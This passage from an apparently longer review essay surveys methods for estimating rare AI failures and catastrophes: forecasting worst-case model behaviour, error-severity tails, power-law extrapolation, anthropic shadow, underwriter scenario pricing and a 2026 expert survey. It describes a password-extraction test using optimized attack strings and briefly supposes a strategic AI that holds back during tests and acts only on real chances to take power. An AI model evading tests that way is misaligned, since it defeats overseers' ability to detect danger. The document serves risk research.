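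A generalized Pareto fit would allow for a heavier tail but would not help here. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a forecast based only on common inputs cannot succeed if a model's behaviour on them is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues did better. For each topic, one model wrote all their requests from the same instruction, so the requests were probably more alike than those of real users.

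### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test part and a large deployment part. They use the test part to forecast the highest scores in the deployment part, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. They draw a new split at every step because adjusting the model on a fixed split made the forecast accurate only for that split.

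A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In an early trial, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the riskiest input's chance of causing a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore ignores any part of an adjustment that would make the forecast more accurate by raising an input's risk.

The researchers tested the method mainly in two artificial settings. In the password game, a model has a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. About one prompt in 300 ends in a string of characters that the researchers optimized to extract the password. In the gridworld, a simulated agent has to reach a goal on a small grid, and about one grid in 650 is full of traps. The table gives results on passwords, grids and prompts held out of training. Direct risk training trains the model to fail less, without regard to the forecast.

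| Setting | Test inputs | Deployment inputs | Cut in squared error | Cut from direct risk training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password game | 44 | 891 | 60-fold | Less than 6-fold |
| Gridworld | 96 | 1,920 | 14-fold | 15-fold |
| Toxic user prompts, gentler version of the method | 250 | 2,050 | 3.2-fold | Not compared |

In the password game, the typical forecast error fell from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to about 0.3. In the gridworld, direct risk training did as well as the new method, but adding a simple correction to each forecast afterwards put the new method ahead, at 52-fold against 26-fold. On toxic prompts, the main method badly damaged the models, and most of the replies that Schwarzer and Niekum sampled consisted of asterisks. The gentler version, which limits how far training can move the scores, left a model that answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. In the illustrated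 case, it reduced the error from 1.8 orders of magnitude to less than 0.3.

Training against a measure can also make the measure less trustworthy. The score in the password game covers only the first word of a reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this with a four-billion-parameter model. Before training, it revealed the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, and in 170 of those it did so only after the first word. After training, it never did.

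A more serious limit is that this training needs examples of the rare kind of input. The held-out passwords were new to the model, but the tricks for extracting them were the same types used in training. A developer can train against a trick or add it to the test only if someone has already thought of it, so the method is most useful for making many forecasts from small tests of familiar dangers.

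### Equally accurate models with different errors

These forecasts all estimate how likely a bad response is, but not how severe it would be. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) measured the severity of errors by putting 10,000 factual questions, across eight subjects and five levels of difficulty, to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other models graded each answer in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (mostly invented, such as a fictitious court case). Two model judges graded most answers and agreed only moderately. Three people also graded a sample of 519 answers, and their average grades were more reliable.

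Wang borrows a measure from seismology, the slope b. Each extra point of severity makes errors 10^b times rarer, so a lower b means a heavier tail. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes. That count uses grades based on human consensus. With the judges' grades alone, it is 31.

The main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both got 58.6% of questions wrong but had slopes of 0.66 and 1.12. At those slopes, errors two points worse should be about 20 times rarer for DeepSeek and about 175 times rarer for Ministral. Yet by the judges' grades, both models made about 4,260 errors of grade 3 or above per million questions. The slopes are a poor way to compare the models because the lines can start at different grades. In Wang's fits to the full set of questions, DeepSeek's line starts at grade 0.5 and Ministral's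 at 2.5.

Counting severe errors directly is more convincing. Among pairs of models with similar error rates, 58 differed significantly in how often they made errors of grade 3 or above. So models with similar accuracy can differ in how severe their errors are, even though Wang's main example of this is a bad one. The absolute counts are probably too high, because the judges in a small pilot flagged about five times as many severe errors as a person did.

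The slope, b, also depends on how the analysis is set up. With Wang's usual cut-offs, larger models tend to have heavier tails (a correlation of −0.56 between size and b), but with a fixed cut-off of 1.5 they tend to have lighter ones (+0.84). Merging the nine grades into five almost completely changes the ranking of the models. Because the grades are only ranks, like those in the incident databases, b cannot be converted into a tail exponent for harm.

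Wang also tested whether errors on easy questions predict severe errors on hard ones. The forecasts only weakly predicted which models would make severe errors more often, with a rank correlation of 0.44, below Wang's success threshold of 0.75. They were too low for 17 of the 21 models and came within a factor of 1.5 for only four. The average slopes were similar for easy and hard questions, at 0.92 and 0.96, but hard questions produced more errors at every grade. An analyst could therefore get the shape of the tail right and still underestimate the number of severe errors, because people ask harder questions in practice than those in the test.

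Mild and severe errors seem to have partly different causes. When the three human graders classified the errors, 71% of the mildest were failures to recall a fact and none were fabrications. Among the more severe ones, 14% were failures of recall and 39% were fabrications. This looks like evidence for two populations, but Wang's scale defines its top two grades as fabrication, so the definition produces some of the difference. (The study of workplace injuries at seven companies had a similar problem.)

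### From test inputs to real incidents

When a test omits a kind of input that appears in deployment, it creates a small version of the two-population problem, in which researchers can measure the error of a one-tail forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately worsened this problem by testing a model on only the mildest family of password prompts and deploying it on the others. The typical error grew from 1.8 orders of magnitude to 3.7, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

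A bigger test helps only if it is very big. If the rare kind of input makes up a fraction ε of all inputs, a test needs about 3/ε inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of that kind. For the ten highest scores to come mostly from that kind, the test needs well over 10/ε inputs, which is more than a billion if the kind makes up one input in 100 million. Analysts of real incidents face a harder problem because they cannot choose to draw a larger sample.

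They could, however, copy the idea of scoring cases in which nothing happened. A developer could put an agent back into the same situation thousands of times and count how often it breaks the rules. For the Hugging Face intrusion, this might show whether the agent would break in once in ten runs of that test or once in a million, which nobody can tell from a single incident report.

None of these experiments covers the step from responses to harm. Jones and colleagues forecast p, a probability, which can't go above 1 and, for a given request, is the same whether the person asking about a nerve agent is idly curious or has a laboratory. On Wang's scale, an invented court ruling gets a 4 even if a lawyer checks and discards it, while a wrong number in an otherwise correct answer could get a 2 and lead to a fatal overdose. To forecast deaths or financial losses, analysts would also need to know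 how often people act on a bad response and how much damage follows.

These forecasts also assume that the model treats test inputs like any others. A strategic AI of the kind Bostrom describes would act only when it expected to succeed, so the dangerous inputs would be real opportunities to take power, and a test might contain none. If it contains none, ε in Schwarzer and Niekum's formula is zero for the test but not for the deployment, and making the test larger doesn't help.

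Testers would have to stage opportunities that the AI mistook for real ones, but they would only need to fool it occasionally. If it acted on one staged opportunity in 1,000, then 3,000 trials would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it could always tell staged opportunities from real ones, no number of trials would be enough.

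## Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe from lesser incidents

To estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe from a record of lesser incidents, an analyst must first decide whether the one-tail or the two-population model fits that record better. Choosing between the models takes more incidents than one might expect.

### How many incidents it takes to tell the models apart

In a one-tail model with tail exponent a = 1 for incidents that kill at least one person, one fatal incident in 100 kills more than 100 people, and one in 1,000 kills more than 1,000. In the rival two-population model, ordinary incidents follow the same curve up to 100 deaths but never kill more than that. A separate process causes catastrophes at a low, unknown rate.

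Suppose there have been 100 fatal incidents, none with more than 100 deaths. Both models account equally well for the sizes of these incidents, so only the lack of larger ones helps distinguish between them. The chance of seeing no larger incidents is 0.99^100, or 37%, under the one-tail model and close to 100% under the cutoff model. This favours the cutoff by 2.7 to 1. An analyst who started with even odds should now give the cutoff a probability of 73%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 300 fatal incidents, with none above 100 deaths.

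An analyst who compares only the number of events with more than 1,000 deaths needs about 3,000 incidents to reach a ratio of 20 to 1. The table shows how much that number depends on the tail exponent.

| Tail exponent a | Incidents needed, comparing events above 100 deaths | Incidents needed, comparing events above 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 94 |
| 1 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 95,000 |
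| 2 | 30,000 | 3 million |

The analyst also has to estimate *a* from the same incidents, and with 100 incidents the standard error is about 0.1. The odds in favour of the cutoff are about 13 to 1 if *a* is 0.8, but only 1.5 to 1 if it is 1.2.

An analyst who chooses the cutoff after seeing the data, and puts it just above the largest recorded incident, will also always find some evidence for it. The typical odds in favor of such a cutoff are 2 to 1 even if the power law has none, so 2.7 to 1 is weak evidence.

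Even a catastrophe would not necessarily show whether AI incidents follow a single tail or come from two populations. Under the one-tail model, 100 fatal incidents have a 2% chance of including one with at least 5,000 deaths. If a separate process that always kills at least 5,000 people causes one fatal incident in 1,000, that chance is about 10%, so a catastrophe would be evidence for two populations by a ratio of roughly 5 to 1. If the separate process causes only one incident in 100,000, the chance is 0.1%, and the same catastrophe would be evidence for a single tail by 20 to 1.

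The real AI record is harder to use than this invented one, because public databases mostly sort harm into ranked categories and one disputed case can determine the result of the test. If the Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people, was an AI incident, either ordinary AI incidents can kill more than 100 people or the crash came from the second process.

### What a quiet record rules out

Engineers can sometimes prove a cutoff without statistics. For example, a robotaxi that hits a wall cannot kill more people than are in it or near it. But an analyst who knew that cutoff and had data on a million such crashes still couldn't use them to estimate how often an AI system helps someone release a pathogen.

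The only direct evidence about the rate of AI catastrophes is the time that has passed without one. If catastrophes happen at random at a constant yearly rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so T years without a catastrophe imply, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/T. Ten such years put the rate below about 0.3 a year, and it would take about 3,000 to put it below 0.001 a year.

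If the 100 fatal incidents in the example occurred over ten years, the one-tail model predicts one event per century with more than 1,000 deaths. The two-population model allows anywhere from zero to 30 such events per century.

Assuming a constant rate also makes the upper limit too low if the risk has been growing. If the rate doubles every year as people use more AI, the past ten years contain only about two years' worth of risk at today's rate, and the limit rises from 0.3 to 1.5 catastrophes a year, which rules out almost nothing. If a catastrophe requires an AI that is able to take power, and no such AI has existed yet, then T is zero and the record sets no upper limit.

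### Borrowing a distribution from something similar

For the warehouse robot, Perrier takes the missing numbers from similar machines. Engineers start with the picking times of robots that do not use AI, then refit the curve as the AI robot produces its own data. The rare extreme failures follow a generalized Pareto distribution, and experts have to choose both its shape ξ and the probability ε.

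New data soon improve this model's estimates for ordinary failures but hardly affect those for extreme ones. Until an extreme failure happens, two experts who disagree about ξ, which sets how heavy the tail is, have no reason to change their minds. Their disagreement matters because ξ strongly affects the estimated chance of a catastrophe. If extreme failures cost at least $1 million and follow a power law, one in a million of them costs over $1 billion when ξ is 0.5, compared with one in 1,000 when ξ is 1.

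Perrier recommends checking the fitted curve with a standard test. One suggestion, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, looks at the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed curves. A type of failure with a share of one in 10,000 can shift the curve by at most 0.0001, and the test would need almost 200 million picks to detect that. An engineer who just looked at the worst failures would probably notice after a few tens of thousands. (Perrier's other suggestion, the Anderson–Darling test, gives more weight to the tails.)

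Borrowing a tail works reasonably well for a picking robot, because there are other picking robots to borrow from, but it is much less clear what an AI catastrophe resembles. The table gives the share of events in each of four tails from other fields that are at least 1,000 times as large as the smallest event in that tail.

| Source of the borrowed tail | Tail exponent a | Share at least 1,000 times the threshold |
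|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks, by deaths | 1.4 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Western North American blackouts, by power lost | 0.98 | 1 in 900 |
| Nuclear accidents, by cost | 0.55 | 1 in 45 |
| Interstate wars, by battle deaths | 0.53 | 1 in 40 |

If one analyst thought of AI as a weapon for terrorists and another thought of it as a party to a war, their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe would differ by a factor of 400. No AI data could yet show which estimate is more accurate.

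### Deriving a heavy tail from a threshold

Perrier's other 2025 proposal, the toy model in which a fluctuating control parameter crosses a threshold, is an attempt to derive a heavy tail instead of assuming one. The loss depends on d, the distance between the threshold and where the parameter lands beyond it. The tail can be heavy or not, depending on whether the loss rises or falls as d increases.

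Suppose the loss is proportional to d^(−m), so it grows without limit as d approaches zero. The worst losses then come from events that barely cross the threshold.

1. For the loss to exceed y, d has to be smaller than some distance proportional to y^(−1/m).
2. If the parameter has a smooth density around the threshold, its chance of landing in a very short interval is proportional to the interval's length.
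3. The chance of a loss above y is therefore proportional to y^(−1/m), which is a power law with tail exponent a = 1/m.

When m = 1, a loss ten times as large requires a crossing ten times as close to the threshold, which is a tenth as likely. This holds for any smooth probability density that isn't zero at the threshold, so even a normally distributed parameter produces power-law losses.

If the loss instead rises with the distance d beyond the threshold, in proportion to d^m, a huge loss occurs only when the parameter is far beyond the threshold. If the parameter has an upper limit, so does the loss. If the parameter has a power-law tail with exponent b, the loss has one with exponent b/m. In this second case, the heavy tail comes from the parameter's own distribution rather than from the threshold.

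Perrier's main example does not meet a condition that the theorem requires. The theorem concludes that limiting the chance of a very large loss is effectively the same as limiting the chance of crossing the threshold at all. This requires the distance d from the threshold that produces a loss of y to shrink to zero as y grows, so the loss must grow without limit near the threshold. The example is a fold, a standard form from catastrophe theory, in which the state of the system grows as the square root of d. Bigger losses then need greater distances, so the theorem's conclusion does not follow.

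The chance of a very large loss depends heavily on how the loss varies with the distance past the threshold, d. Suppose d follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the loss at d = 1 is $1 billion. If the loss is proportional to 1/d, about 10% of crossings cost more than $10 billion. If it is proportional to the square root of d, a loss above $10 billion requires d to exceed 100, which has a probability of e^(−100), or practically zero.

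So the derivation is only as good as the reason for assuming that losses grow without limit near the threshold. Perrier says this assumption is common in some catastrophe models. Cascades nearly justify it, because their average size, 1/(1 − r), grows without limit as the branching ratio r rises towards 1. If r varies from day to day with a smooth density near 1, the average cascade size has a power-law tail with a = 1. But the assumption seems odd for most AI risks, since it implies that a system slightly past the threshold does more harm than one far past it.

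Nobody has identified a real parameter for AI, and Perrier says its meaning is open to debate. If someone did find one, tracking how close it came to the threshold would provide evidence about catastrophes even if none had happened.

### Extrapolating from disasters to extinction

The economist Robin Hanson applied the one-tail model to human extinction in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007). He collected published tail exponents for many kinds of disaster, which ranged from 12 for the energy of windstorms to 0.26 for deaths from whooping cough and measles. The exponent for deaths was 1.35 for floods and 0.41 for both earthquakes and wars. With an exponent below 1, most of the expected deaths come from the very largest events, so Hanson asked how often such an event would end humanity.

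Hanson assumed that humanity needs at least 100 survivors living near one another, partly because groups of about seventy people seem to have settled Polynesia and the New World. No disaster in the records killed most people on Earth, so Hanson also had to guess the curve's shape at that scale, and tried two versions.

One version assumes that people are about equally vulnerable, so any disaster strong enough to kill as many people as are alive would kill everyone. Extending the power law for wars then gives roughly a one in 1,000 chance of extinction each year.

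The other version assumes that some people are much harder to kill than others. If T is the population and S is the number of deaths that the power law alone would give, the actual number of deaths D satisfies 1/D = 1/S + 1/T. When S equals the population, half of the population dies. When S is ten times the population, 91% dies. For only 100 of eight billion people to survive, S has to be 80 million times the population. The yearly chance of a disaster that leaves fewer than 100 survivors is then one in 500,000, and the yearly chance of one that kills everybody, either directly or through the collapse that follows, is below one in three million.

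Estimates from the same war data therefore differ by a factor of at least 500, depending on an assumption that no past war can test. The tail exponent matters much less. With Clauset's figure of 0.53 instead of 0.41, wars severe enough to kill eight billion people become about five times rarer relative to wars with 10,000 deaths.

Hanson calls the analysis very crude and treats the power law as a reference case rather than a finding. For AI, the choice between the two versions would depend on the kind of catastrophe. An accident that destroys power grids would spare people who live without electricity, as in the second version. An AI with the goal of killing everyone could search for survivors, which is closer to the first.

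### Whether survivors underestimate the risk

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that the record of the past makes extinction look less likely than it is, because people can study that record only if their species survived. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the set of histories that nobody could observe.

In one example, each period of history has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives only 10% of eruptions. Each period therefore has a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that life survives. Survivors would find an eruption in only one period out of 11, so the true chance is 5.5 times the rate they observe.

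In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He points out that survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, since life is far more likely to last if they are. We can check this with a record of 11 periods that contains one eruption. The table compares a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption per period with a 1 in 11 chance.

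| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 10% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 70 to 1 |

The anthropic-shadow argument relies on the middle row. But if we take the whole record into account, the observed rate is a good estimate, and it improves as the record gets longer. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth but whose existence does not depend on its volcanoes. The Martian has the same evidence about eruptions as the Earthling, so both should reach the same estimate.

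*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar argument about an imaginary planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. The colour gives the inhabitants no information about the risk beyond their historical record. Thomas expects some philosophers to disagree, because the argument depends on how a person should reason about being one observer among many. But the table uses only ordinary probability, and anyone who keeps the 5.5-fold correction has to explain why survival should not count as evidence.

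If Thomas is right, analysts do not need to adjust the 3/T rule for their own survival. The rule is quite informative about natural hazards. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so a constant natural extinction rate is probably below one in 67,000 a year. Observer selection matters less for AI because the record is so short. It also doesn't affect estimates for catastrophes that kill thousands, since plenty of people survive to record them.

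### Writing scenarios and pricing them

Analysts can ask people to imagine catastrophes that the incident record doesn't cover. *Dark Speculation* proposes a regularly repeated exercise in which one group writes detailed accounts of AI catastrophes and another, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates the probability and cost of each. The aim is to counter what the paper calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience.

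The idea comes from terrorism insurance. The US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind blowing towards the north-east. Insurers know what they cover in each neighbourhood, so they can estimate their losses reasonably well.

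*Dark Speculation* sorts possible catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. Writing scenarios moves events from the first group to the second. The analyst can then add up the expected losses. For example, suppose underwriters price three scenarios:

| Invented scenario | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss per year |
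|---|---|---|---|
| Long failure of a major AI provider | 1 in 100 | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Attack on a national power grid | 1 in 500 | $300 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 2,000 | $2 trillion | $1 billion |

The total is $2.1 billion a year, but it would be $11.1 billion if the chance of the pandemic were one in 200. That chance is the least certain number in the table, and it affects the total the most.

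The Atlanta exercise offers little help with that number, because insurers estimate what they would lose if the bomb went off, not how likely the bomb is. Their answers help estimate severity, but the two-population model lacks a rate. A bomb on that exact corner at that exact time is also extremely unlikely, so each scenario has to represent a class of similar events. The total then counts some risks twice if the classes overlap and misses others if there are gaps between them.

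The paper acknowledges that its method cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. It argues that the method would still do better than relying on observed events alone, and that it could also reduce exaggerated fears, because people have to turn a vague worry into a specific chain of events before assigning it a probability. That seems right, although the improvement depends on underwriters giving sensible probabilities to events that nobody has seen. The paper recommends keeping the underwriters independent of the people who write the scenarios, which would at least prevent anyone from estimating the probability of their own scenario.

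### What experts expect by 2030

The most detailed published estimates of this kind come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts that ran from September to November 2025. Each expert assessed the risks they knew best from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 points among the five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own answers.

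The severity levels came from MIT FutureTech's scale, which defines a catastrophe as over a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or comparable damage of another kind. Experts had to use the most severe level that applied. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for four of the risks, first if companies and governments continue as they are, then if they take practical, affordable precautions.

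| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The categories overlap, since an AI that helps make a bioweapon could belong to either of the first two rows, and one catastrophe could make others more likely. It would therefore be wrong to combine the risks as if they were independent, which would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the overall chance, which could be as low as 21.5% if all the answers describe much the same events.

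The experts disagreed more than the intervals suggest, because the intervals measure only how much the average might change with a different sample of experts. If half the experts said 1% and half said 42%, the average would be 21.5%, which neither group believes. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts diverged sharply on how likely the catastrophic level was, while their typical estimates of expected harm clustered around the middle of the scale.

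The numbers may be too high. The participants specialize in AI risk, some of them volunteered, and each rated only risks in their own area. Research on long-range forecasting has found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. Forecasting tournaments, for instance, have produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

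But the tournaments used a much higher threshold, about 800 million deaths instead of one million. If a = 1, an event 800 times as deadly is 800 times as rare, so 21.5% would become about 0.03%, well within the tournaments' range. The two groups may therefore disagree less than they seem to. This conversion is rough, because the 21.5% includes catastrophes that kill nobody, and because it assumes that incidents of all sizes lie on a single tail, which is in dispute.

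The low financial threshold also makes the survey a poor guide to the worst outcomes. A cyberattack that costs $100 billion and an AI that kills everyone are both rated 5, so even if the 21.5% figure were exactly right, we wouldn't know how much of it was the chance of extinction. Asking separately about a million deaths, 100 million deaths and the death of everyone would have shown whether the experts expect a smooth tail or a gap.

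It will also be hard to tell whether the experts were right. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year, far below the upper limit of roughly 30% a year that ten years without a catastrophe would set. If dangerous capabilities cause no catastrophe by 2030, that will favour an estimate of zero over the average expert's estimate by only 1.3 to 1.
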